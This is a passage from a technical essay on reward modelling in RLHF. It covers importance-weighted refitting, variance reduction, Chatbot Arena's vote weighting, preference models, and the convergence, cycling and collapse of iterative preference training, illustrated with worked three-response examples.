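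The ratio in square brackets is the *importance weight*. Multiplying each comparison's loss by this weight makes the fit converge to the projected reward for t, without any new labels.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the weight for pairs drawn independently from an old policy when the target is a new one:

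[π_new(y)/π_old(y)] · [π_new(y')/π_old(y')].

The choice probability cancels from the numerator and denominator if the same population of annotators would judge the new pairs.

The older policy from before produces A, B and C 30%, 30% and 40% of the time, and the current policy produces them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time. A–B comparisons therefore get a weight of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and comparisons of A or B with C get a weight of 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375.

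| Pair | Share of the older policy's comparisons | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 27% | 2.25 | 69% |
| A–C | 36% | 0.375 | 15% |
| B–C | 36% | 0.375 | 15% |

The rewards change from (0.65, 0.82, 0) to (0.87, 0.60, 0), so A now ranks above B. The new rewards are the ones the developer would have got from unlimited comparisons of the current policy's own responses.

Reweighting shifts error between pairs but can't eliminate it. Before weighting, the fitted probability is off by 14 points for A–B and by 11 for each pair with C. Afterwards, it is off by 3 points for A–B and by 15 for each pair with C. The developer also has to choose the target, which can't be determined from the data. For instance, the weights that Procaccia and colleagues proposed for near-duplicates are designed for responses spread evenly over the response space. With those weights, the model would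 rank B first here.

### The cost in noise

Reweighting makes the result depend more heavily on fewer labels. In the example, 1,000 reweighted comparisons from the older policy measure A's lead about as precisely as 430 comparisons from the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. The main sampling term shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a largest weight of 10 could take 100 times as much data.

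Reweighting also requires *overlap*, meaning that every pair in the target must have some chance of appearing in the data. Suppose a policy produces C only 0.1% of the time, and the developer wants the reward model that would be fitted if all three pairs were equally common. Among 10,000 comparisons, about 20 would compare C with A or B, and those 20 labels would get two-thirds of the total weight. If C never appeared, reweighting could not correct for the missing comparisons.

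Language models give every possible response some probability, so overlap always holds in theory. In practice, the weights for long texts are extreme because each weight is the product of the probability ratios for every token in both responses. If the new policy makes every token in two 100-token responses 5% more likely, the weight for that pair is 1.05 to the power of 200, or about 17,000. Developers often *flatten* the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, which reduces the noise but moves the projection only part of the way toward the one for the new policy.

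They also need to know how likely each pair was to enter the dataset. The formula with two ratios is wrong if an algorithm or an existing reward model picked the pairs. The denominator must then be the probability of selecting that particular pair. A rule that always picks the pair whose predicted preference is nearest 50% gives many pairs a probability of zero.

Public datasets often come without this information. Weighted preference optimization, an earlier method for DPO, uses only the current policy's probabilities as weights. Ackermann and colleagues show that this gives the correct target only if the old policy produced all responses equally often. In the example, this weighting would raise the A–B share to 63% instead of 69%, still enough to put A first.

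### Off-policy correction in practice

Ackermann and colleagues apply importance weights during reinforcement learning, as the policy moves away from the responses that annotators compared. They train a reward model, train the policy on it for 100,000 samples, and compute how likely the new policy is to produce each response in the original dataset. They then retrain the reward model on the same labels with the new weights and continue. They also compute the KL penalty relative to the latest policy instead of the original one, since the new reward model should be more accurate near the latest policy.

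In a toy problem with a two-dimensional response and a very small reward network, ordinary training improved the policy at first and then made it worse. Reweighting the comparisons with the full weights brought the policy close to the best possible one in three rounds.

The method raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter Pythia language model against reference summaries of Reddit posts from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. It raised the win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 80.5% to 89.6%. A larger reward model supplied the labels and judged the results, but the gain was similar when GPT-4.1 nano did both (57.0% to 70.4%). Training took about 19% longer.

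It is doubtful that much of this came from the weights. In the language experiments, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001. A comparison that is 10⁴⁰ times less likely under the new policy than under the old one would still keep about 91% of its weight, so reweighting can hardly have changed the projection. They also tested changing only the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model. In that single-run comparison, ordinary training reached 59.6%, the new penalty alone 67.5%, and the full method 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Most of the two-round gain therefore appeared without any reweighting. The ablations didn't include a run that retrained the reward model with equal weights, which would have isolated the effect of reweighting.

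The labels also always favoured the response that the larger reward model scored higher, so the data included no annotator disagreement. The experiments test whether a small network can track a large one as the policy changes, so the misspecification is of a different kind from the one in the running example.

### Reducing noise without moving the target

A developer who is happy with the target may simply want a more precise estimate of it. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, propose variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO) for this purpose. It first trains an auxiliary model, usually a more flexible one that predicts the choice probability of each pair directly. The main reward model or policy then minimises the sum of three terms:

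- the usual loss on the human labels
- minus the loss the auxiliary model would expect on the same pairs
- plus the loss the auxiliary model would expect on fresh pairs from the reference policy.

If the reference policy also produced the labelled pairs, the last two terms cancel on average, so the projected reward stays the same. They don't cancel in any particular dataset. If the labelled pairs happen to include C too often, these two terms approximately correct for that excess. The third term requires no human labels, so the developer can use as many fresh pairs as compute allows.

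Ye and colleagues prove that this reduces the variance of the estimate when the main model is misspecified and the auxiliary one is accurate. When the main model is correct, there is no gain in large samples, because the method removes only the noise caused by the random choice of pairs. A correct model has no systematic error on any pair, so that choice adds no noise. The noise in annotators' answers remains. In the running example, a perfect auxiliary model would cut the variance of A's lead by only about 1% for the current policy's pairs, and by 6% when all three pairs are equally common.

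The experimental gains were much larger. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, GPT-4o-mini chose VRPO's responses over DPO's 77–81% of the time. But the gains were modest on the Reddit summaries, which Ye and colleagues attributed to an inaccurate reference policy.

A text model may misfit its data far more than three scores do, so there may be more noise to remove. But another of their experiments suggests something else contributes. They trained a model to write positive film reviews, with labels that followed the Bradley–Terry formula, and used DPO's own fitted reward as the auxiliary model. The theory predicts no improvement in that case, yet VRPO did better than DPO. They suspect DPO had fitted the preferences poorly.

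The same three terms can also change which policy's pairs the reward is fitted to. If the auxiliary model is accurate, the first two terms cancel on average whichever policy supplied the labelled pairs, leaving only the loss on the fresh pairs. With labelled pairs from the older policy, fresh pairs from the current policy, and an auxiliary model that had learned 0.60, 0.55 and 0.80, the fitted rewards would therefore be (0.87, 0.60, 0). This needs no importance weights, but the result is only as accurate as the auxiliary model's predictions for the fresh pairs.

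### Chatbot Arena

Importance weighting is easiest when there are few items, many votes and a known rule for choosing pairs. Chatbot Arena has all three. It scores whole chatbots, so there are few items, and its operators control how often each pair appears.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the original method in *Chatbot Arena*, using about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. They show a pair more often when another vote on it would shrink the confidence interval more. If two pairs are equally noisy but one has four times as many votes, that pair is shown about an eighth as often. They then divide each vote's loss by the probability of showing that pair, so that the scores converge to the best Bradley–Terry fit for data in which all pairs appear equally often. They also acknowledge that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong, and use White's standard errors, which remain valid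 in that case.

If A, B and C were chatbots on the site, this method would put B first in the long run, even if 60% of the votes compared A with B. An unweighted fit to those votes would put A first.

Gölz and colleagues warn that Arena's practice of collecting extra votes on new and top-ranked models could make its ranking arbitrarily bad for users. The loss can be unbounded when an unweighted fit uses correlated pairs. If the comparisons are weighted to restore equal frequencies, their bound for independently drawn pairs applies instead, so the top-ranked model can be worse than the best one by at most a factor of order β².

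In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited two million Arena comparisons of 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Some of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They found that models from OpenAI or Google reached daily sampling rates of up to 34%, about ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI. They write that Arena does not appear to use its published sampling rule. They also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but listed only 47 as retired.

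Unequal sampling alone doesn't shift a correctly weighted ranking. It makes the scores of rarely shown models noisier and gives the favoured companies more training data, which was one of the audit's main complaints. Removing models is harder to correct for. A retired model is never compared with models added later, so those pairs have no votes to reweight, and their results have to be estimated from shared opponents. Those estimates can be badly wrong, as with the missing pairs in the running example.

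Giving all pairs equal weight also makes the ranking depend on which models are on the list. In the earlier near-duplicate example, adding a close copy of A to a list of A, B and C moved A from second place to first. A company that submits several similar models could therefore change the order of the others, even with perfect weighting. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, but their main concern was that companies could publish only the best-scoring variant.

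Arena has since made its calculations easier to inspect. It has released Arena-Rank, the software behind all its current leaderboards, and its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that a public log has recorded every change of method since July 2025. Outside researchers who analyse the votes still correct for unequal sampling. For example, *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) uses the inverse-probability weights from Chiang and colleagues.

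The noise that weights add is a problem for such a leaderboard. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026, the confidence range for the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard ran from 1st to 29th place. The paper's method keeps the inverse-probability weights and the equal-frequency target, but adds an AI judge's predictions for prompts that people haven't voted on. Weighted human votes correct the judge's bias, much as human labels correct the auxiliary model in VRPO. In large samples, the resulting estimate is never noisier than one based on the weighted votes alone. In simulations, the method cut the cost of evaluation by up to 53% at the same precision.

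Sargent and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a platform can concentrate its votes. Unless the judge is perfect, the platform must keep showing some randomly chosen pairs, however many votes it already has. Otherwise some weights grow without bound and the usual confidence intervals fail.

### Predicting each pair directly

Reweighting still fits a Bradley–Terry model, and the weights determine which projection onto that model results. A preference model avoids the projection by predicting the choice for each pair directly. Munos and colleagues call such a model "essentially invariant" to the distribution of its training data, though this requires a flexible enough network and enough labels on every pair that matters. The model can then minimize the loss on each pair separately by predicting its true probability, so giving one pair more weight doesn't change the best prediction for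 another.

If the network is too limited, its fit again depends on the choice of pairs. Suppose it can't distinguish A from B when the other response is C. It then has to predict the same probability for both pairs, and the best prediction is the average of the two true probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears. That is 67.5% if the two pairs are equally common, but 57.5% if A–C comparisons are nine times as common as B–C ones. AuxDPO adds free parameters to get around a similar limitation in the policy network.

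If annotators never compare A with B, a preference model has no labels for that pair and has to extrapolate from similar texts. It might do better or worse than the Bradley–Terry model, which gets this pair backwards, and developers would need labels on the pair to find out. Even with 20 labels on A–B, the standard error of the observed rate is 11 percentage points, so the preference model's extra flexibility can make it less accurate, as it did slightly in the Chatbot Arena data. Developers can check a preference model the same way as a reward model, by changing the weights on the comparisons and comparing the model's predictions with new labels for each type of pair.

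Even with a perfect preference model, the developer has to decide how to turn pairwise probabilities into a policy. If the developer averages them, the order of A and B again depends on how common C is. Without a KL penalty, Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats, would always produce A however common C is in the data, because most annotators prefer A to B and to C. But 40% of annotators rank A last, so a developer who wants a broadly acceptable answer might prefer B. With a preference model, the developer makes this choice explicitly by choosing the objective, whereas with a reward model it depends on which comparisons happened to be collected.

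The two objectives can differ even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, 2.20 and 0.69. If the policy must produce the first response twice as often as the second, it gets the highest average reward, 0.73, by producing only those two. But a policy that always produces the third response, with a reward of 0.69, beats that policy in 50.5% of comparisons. Switching to a preference model therefore removes the dependence on the pairs, but it can also change which policy is best.

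In their text summarisation experiment, the best policy trained with a preference model beat one trained with a reward model in about 60% of comparisons, as judged by a large language model. They caution that this doesn't establish which approach is better, because the result also depends on how good the two learned models were.

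## Collecting and refitting in rounds

Reweighting reuses old labels, but many developers collect new ones instead. In *iterative RLHF*, they sample pairs from the trained policy, ask annotators to compare the responses in each pair, refit the reward model, train the policy again, and repeat. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), Anthropic's researchers first used it in 2022 because their reward models were unreliable at high scores, where data was scarce. Meta also updated its reward models repeatedly for Llama 2 in 2023, using comparisons of responses from its latest chat models.

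Repetition creates a feedback loop. The policy determines which pairs annotators see, the pairs determine the projected reward, and the reward determines the next policy. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this loop as a map from one policy to the next. With unlimited labels and training that reaches the best policy each time, the map has two steps:

- fit r, the projected reward for pairs drawn independently from the current policy π
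- replace π with the policy proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

The current policy is the only thing in the map that changes between rounds, so if the ranking of two responses changes, it can't be because the annotators changed their opinions.

### The running example in rounds

Suppose the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often, the KL penalty has a weight of 0.5, and the first pairs come from the reference policy.

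| Round | Rewards of A, B, C | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 0.77, 0 | 42% A, 48% B, 10% C |
| 2 | 0.91, 0.65, 0 | 57% A, 34% B, 9% C |
| 3 | 0.69, 0.42, 0 | 55% A, 32% B, 14% C |
| 4 | 0.66, 0.45, 0 | 52% A, 34% B, 14% C |
| Many | 0.70, 0.48, 0 | 53% A, 34% B, 13% C |

In the first round, C makes up a third of the responses, and B gets the highest reward because it beats C so often. Training on that reward cuts C's share to 10%, well below the 2/7 at which A and B tie, so the next fit ranks A first even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed. A then stays first, and the loop settles.

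A developer who stopped after one round would have a policy that favours B, even though most annotators prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. Social choice theorists would call A the *Condorcet winner*, meaning the response that wins a majority vote against each of the others. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that ordinary RLHF doesn't always favour a Condorcet winner.

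Chen and colleagues mainly analyse identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that in effect uses a response's average win rate as its reward. They show that no single sampling distribution makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first for every set of preferences that has one, but that for each such set, some distribution does. A distribution that nearly always produces the winner is enough, because the winner's average win rate is then about 50% and every other response's is lower. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to pairs of independently drawn responses ranks them by the same win rates, so both results also apply to its ranking.

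Iteration can therefore help by moving the sampling towards responses that people prefer, but more optimisation per round isn't necessarily better. With a KL weight of 0.1, the second round in the example produces a policy that writes A 98% of the time. In the third round, 97% of sampled pairs would contain identical responses, which provide no information for fitting the reward model.

### Errors that new pairs correct, and errors they can't reach

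New pairs keep the reward model up to date with the policy. Ackermann and colleagues' importance weights can do this without new labels, but only if the old data contain enough of the relevant pairs.

New pairs also expose responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose too few labels in the first round led the model to give C a reward of 1.5 instead of 0. With a KL weight of 0.5, training would raise C's share to 70%. About nine in ten of the next pairs would include C, and annotators would mostly choose A or B when either was paired with C, so the next reward model would have plenty of evidence against C.

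Rewards that are too low are harder to correct. If the model gave B a reward of −2 instead of 0.77, B's share would fall to 0.4%. About 70 of 10,000 new pairs would still include B, perhaps enough to reveal the mistake. But with a KL weight of 0.1, B would appear about once in 500 billion responses. Annotators would almost certainly never see it again, and if the reward model were fitted only to new pairs, the data would contain no evidence that B was good.

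So the KL penalty also keeps some variety in the comparisons. A developer who needs a weaker penalty can add pairs from another source, but this moves the projection.

### Preferences that form a cycle

The running example settles, but with other preferences the policy can keep changing forever. Suppose annotators pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time. If the policy produces the three responses equally often, each wins half of its comparisons on average, so the fitted rewards are equal and training doesn't change the policy.

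Whether the loop returns to equal shares after a small disturbance depends on the KL weight. Write δ_A, δ_B and δ_C for the differences between the current shares and one third. Extra copies of B help A, and extra copies of C hurt it, so A's average win rate becomes

0.5 + 0.1 · (δ_B − δ_C).

The sigmoid has a slope of 1/4 at zero, so for small differences the fitted reward is about four times the distance of the win rate from 50%. Near equal shares, a reward of r changes a response's share by about r/(3β). A's difference from one third in the next round is therefore about

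(4/(3β)) · 0.1 · (δ_B − δ_C),

and the formulas for B and C follow the same pattern around the cycle. On a diagram of the three shares, each round turns the deviation by a quarter turn and multiplies its size by 0.1 · 4√3/(3β), or about

0.23/β.

With a KL weight of 0.5, deviations shrink to 46% of their previous size each round, and the loop settles. If the weight is below about 0.23, deviations grow and the policy rotates. This threshold is the fixed-reference case of a condition that Chen and colleagues prove for DPO. It is higher when preferences are stronger, and is about 0.69 if each response beats the next 80% of the time.

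The table tracks the shares of A, B and C in both cases from the same starting policy, without the approximation for small deviations.

| Round | KL weight 0.5 | KL weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| 1 | 33%, 27%, 40% | 24%, 9%, 67% |
| 2 | 30%, 35%, 35% | 1%, 73%, 25% |
| 3 | 33%, 35%, 32% | 73%, 27%, 1% |
| 4 | 34%, 33%, 33% | 31%, 1%, 68% |

With the weaker penalty, the most common response changes from C to B to A and back to C, because each tends to beat the one before it. The policies from rounds two, three and four each beat the previous policy in 53–54% of comparisons, but the round-four policy wins only 49% of comparisons with the round-one policy. A developer who tested each new policy only against its predecessor would not see this.

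More labels wouldn't stop the rotation, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. A stronger KL penalty would stop it, and so would mixing in responses from a fixed source. If half of the sampled responses came from a policy that produced A, B and C equally often, the threshold would fall from 0.23 to about 0.12. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for any preferences, the loop converges to a single policy from any starting point if the penalty is strong enough, the reference stays at least partly fixed, and a fixed source supplies some of the responses. The loop may also settle under much weaker penalties than their proof requires.

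Developers who train directly on pairwise preferences face the same problem. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that when a policy learns by competing against itself, the average of all the policies can converge while the latest one keeps cycling. The rotating example behaves similarly, with shares that average 35%, 34% and 31% over rounds two to four. Deploying an average of several language models is expensive, so researchers have looked for methods whose latest policy converges.

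Munos and colleagues do this by training each policy against a mixture of itself and the reference policy. They prove that after T rounds, the latest policy's KL divergence from the solution is at most proportional to 1/T. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that plain self-play may need strong regularisation to converge, and removes that requirement by solving a series of more strongly regularised problems.

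The mixture also helped in Munos and colleagues' summarisation experiment. A policy trained against a mixture with a weight of 0.125 on the starting model beat a pure self-play policy in 59% of comparisons and a policy trained only against the starting model in 84%. A large language model judged the summaries, and each method had a single setting of the other training parameters, so the margins may differ with another judge or other settings.

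### When the reference policy moves too

Some developers also replace the reference policy after each round, so that the KL penalty limits only the change from the previous policy. In the cyclic example, the old deviation then remains and the new one adds to it at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, each round multiplies the size of the deviation by

√(1 + (0.23/β)²).

This is greater than 1 for any β, so a stronger KL penalty slows the rotation but cannot stop it. With a KL weight of 0.5, deviations grow by about 10% per round.

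Without a cycle, moving the reference tends to make the policy collapse to one response. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, every round fits the same reward and multiplies the policy by e^(r(y)/β) again, so t rounds give the same result as one round with a KL weight of β/t. For a pair that annotators split 60–40, one round with a KL weight of 0.5 makes the favoured response 2.25 times as common as the other. Ten rounds make it more than 3,000 times as common, although annotators still split 60–40. In the running example, where the fixed reference left A at 53%, a moving reference would raise A's share above 99% within ten rounds.

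Chen and colleagues also analyse partial updates to the reference. Suppose each round sets the new reference by averaging the log-probabilities of the current policy and the original reference, with weights α and 1 − α. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the loop converges to the policy that a single round with a KL weight of β(1 − α) would produce. With α = 0.9, the long-run effect is therefore the same as cutting the KL penalty to a tenth.

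To see how common these behaviours might be, Chen and colleagues built sets of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on several qualities. For each pair, they picked one quality at random and turned the difference in ratings into a choice probability, which gave a table of probabilities for each set. Filtering left 118 tables with cyclic preferences and 4,924 in which preferences strengthened consistently along a ranking. They ran 3,000 rounds of the IPO map on each table. In the cyclic tables, weaker penalties, more on-policy sampling and faster-moving references increased the oscillation on average. In the ranked tables, the same changes concentrated the policy on fewer responses.

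The simulations show that rotation doesn't need a perfectly symmetrical cycle. They don't measure how often people's preferences cycle, because picking a different quality for each pair can create cycles that no group of annotators would produce. They also update probabilities directly instead of training a language model. Real training usually stops before it reaches the best policy, which limits the movement in each round much as a stronger KL penalty would.

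### What it means for the loop to rest

The equality of average win rates also implies a condition that a policy must satisfy if the loop leaves it unchanged. The argument is simplest without a KL penalty, because training then maximises only the average reward.

1. A policy with the highest possible average reward produces only responses that tie for the highest reward. If the loop is at rest, all the responses that π produces therefore have equal rewards.
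2. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a 50% chance for any two responses with equal rewards. It therefore predicts that each response wins half of its comparisons with responses from π.
3. The fit matches the true average win rate of every response that π produces. So in reality, too, each of them wins half.

In symbols, P(y ≻ π) = 1/2 for every y that π produces.

This is part of the condition for a *Nash equilibrium*, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half of the time. The other part is that P(y ≻ π) is at most 1/2 for every response y that π does not produce. On-policy pairs can't show whether this part holds, because annotators never see those responses.

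A policy that always produces C can stay at rest even though 80% of annotators would pick B over C, because its responses are identical and every label is a coin flip. In the running example, the policies that can be at rest are those that always produce the same response, whether A, B or C. Only the policy that always produces A is a Nash equilibrium. In the cyclic example, producing all three equally often is another resting point and the only Nash equilibrium.

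Whether a policy that produces only C keeps doing so depends on how the reward model extrapolates to responses that nobody has compared. If the model scores B above C, training moves the policy towards B, and annotators then judge B. If it scores B below C, the policy continues to produce only C.

With a KL penalty and a reference policy that can produce every response, every response keeps some probability, so unlimited on-policy data would test them all. The loop then settles near a regularised version of the Nash equilibrium, in which both sides of the comparison are penalised for moving away from the reference. When rewards are nearly equal, the fitted reward is about four times the win rate's distance from 50%, so a loop with a KL weight of 0.5 settles near the regularised equilibrium with a weight of 0.125. In the running example, that equilibrium gives A, B and C shares of about 52%,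 34% and 14%.

Munos and colleagues prove that the regularised equilibrium exists and is unique for any preferences. Despite the resemblance, the Bradley–Terry loop isn't guaranteed to reach it, as the rotating example shows.

### Pooling all rounds or keeping only the latest

After a few rounds, a developer has several sets of comparisons and must decide which to use. If the Bradley–Terry model is right and the network can express the reward, every set has the same target, so discarding any of them wastes labels. Otherwise, fitting to the pooled sets gives a compromise between the reward models that best fit each past policy's comparisons.

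In the second round of the running example, fitting only the latest pairs gives rewards of 0.91, 0.65 and 0. Pooling them with an equal number of pairs from the first round gives 0.80, 0.68 and 0, which reduces A's lead from 0.26 to 0.12. A policy trained on the pooled reward produces A 50% of the time and B 40%, a smaller change from the first policy.

The balance between old and new pairs matters more when the old dataset is much larger than the new one. In the earlier example, the older policy produced C 40% of the time, and the current one produces it 10% of the time. The pooled fit ranks B first whenever more than 71% of the sampled pairs are old. A developer who adds 10,000 new pairs to 30,000 old ones would therefore still get the old ranking of A and B. Giving each new pair twice the weight of an old one would put A first.

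Pooling also removes the guarantee for on-policy pairs. Both responses in a pair come from the same round, so across the pooled data they are no longer independent draws from one policy.

In return, pooling damps rotation. If every round contributes the same number of pairs, the newest round makes up only 1/t of the data after t rounds, so it can move the reward only slightly. In the cyclic example, the calculation for small deviations shows that the average deviation rotates more and more slowly and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. With a fixed reference, the loop settles at equal shares however weak the KL penalty is. Keeping the old pairs makes the reward respond more slowly to changes in the policy, which helps when the policy is cycling but hurts when it has changed permanently.

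Munos and colleagues point out that a reward model has to be relearned as the data distribution shifts, while a preference model can be updated with new comparisons while retaining what it has learned. But a policy trained on a preference model can still cycle unless the training method prevents it.

### Theory that assumes a correct model

Much of the recent theory of iterative training is more optimistic, but it assumes that the misspecification that causes these problems is absent. For example, Kim and colleagues prove that on-policy DPO converges quickly, in an analysis where each round uses only the newest batch, but their proof depends on a correct Bradley–Terry model. They say the results still hold with an added error term if the policy class doesn't contain the best policy, but they keep the Bradley–Terry assumption.

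Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, ask whether developers need to explore deliberately, for example by giving uncertain responses a bonus. In their algorithm, each comparison pairs a response from the current policy with one from the fixed reference policy. The learner then refits on all the labels so far and adopts the policy that is best under the new estimate, without any bonus. They prove that *regret*, the total shortfall over T rounds from the best policy under the KL penalty, grows only in proportion to log T. For models of general preferences, the best earlier guarantee was √T, which grows tenfold between 100 and 10,000 rounds while log T doubles.

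The KL penalty makes this possible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy never makes a response more than e^(1/β) times rarer than it is under the reference policy, where β is the weight of the penalty. The learner therefore keeps sampling every response to some extent. The factor e^(1/β) is 7.4 when β is 0.5 but about 22,000 when β is 0.1. It also appears in the regret bound for general preferences, so the guarantee is weak when the penalty is small.

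Wu and colleagues cover Bradley–Terry reward models and general preference models, but in both cases they assume that the learner's model class contains the true model. Their result for general preferences therefore allows cyclic preferences only if the learner fits a model that can represent them. It doesn't apply to a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to cyclic choices.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves a stronger result for an easier goal. The loss counts only the response that the fitted reward ranks first, and does not depend on whether the policy gives the other responses the right probabilities. The learner again pools all the labels and keeps the reference policy fixed. The expected total loss over all rounds stays below a constant, however many rounds there are. For a fixed dataset from the reference policy, the expected loss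 falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

This result also assumes that the model is correct and that every reward the learner considers puts its best response ahead of the others by some minimum margin. The cyclic example has no best response. The running example has a Condorcet winner, but the response that the projected reward ranks highest depends on the pairs, so even unlimited labels on pairs from the reference policy would leave B first.

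All three analyses treat new labels as more information about one fixed reward. They help explain why iterative training can work so well when one reward describes people's choices closely. When the model is misspecified, new labels also change which reward the fit converges to.

### What happens in actual training

Wolf and colleagues ran the most systematic experiment on iterated RLHF. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model over four rounds, collecting preferences on 1,000 prompts in each round. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model supplied the labels in place of people and also measured the results. The reward models they trained had only 70 million parameters. They ran most settings with eight different random seeds.

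In the first round, the policy improved and then got worse as it exploited errors in the small reward model. Its gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. When each round restarted from the original model, the fourth-round policies kept positive gold scores even at high divergence. The gap between the trained and gold reward models narrowed, though most methods gained little after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained.

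The experiment compared three ways of using the accumulated data:

- all comparisons from every round
- only the latest round
- a sample from all rounds, the same size as one round.

Pooling all rounds worked best, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200, but by the fourth round it also had four times as much data as either alternative. The sample of all rounds is a fairer test of the mix of pairs because it is the same size as the latest round, and it did only slightly better than the latest round alone. So most of the benefit of pooling probably came from having more labels, as expected when noise matters more than the projection.

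The starting policy also mattered, and restarting from the original model in every round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from early mistakes, even with a newer reward model, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy, meaning the policy's responses became less varied. Less varied responses also give annotators fewer differences to compare.

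A compromise method, which started each round from a policy partway between the previous round's starting and final policies, improved steadily on average but couldn't fix the worst runs. This method and those that combined reward models from several rounds did better with a 160-million-parameter reward model.

One gold score determined every label, so the labels contained no cycles and no disagreements between annotators. The experiment is evidence that iteration helps when a small network makes errors on unfamiliar responses. To test for rotation, developers would need to collect labels from people who disagree and compare each new policy with several earlier ones, not only the one just before it.
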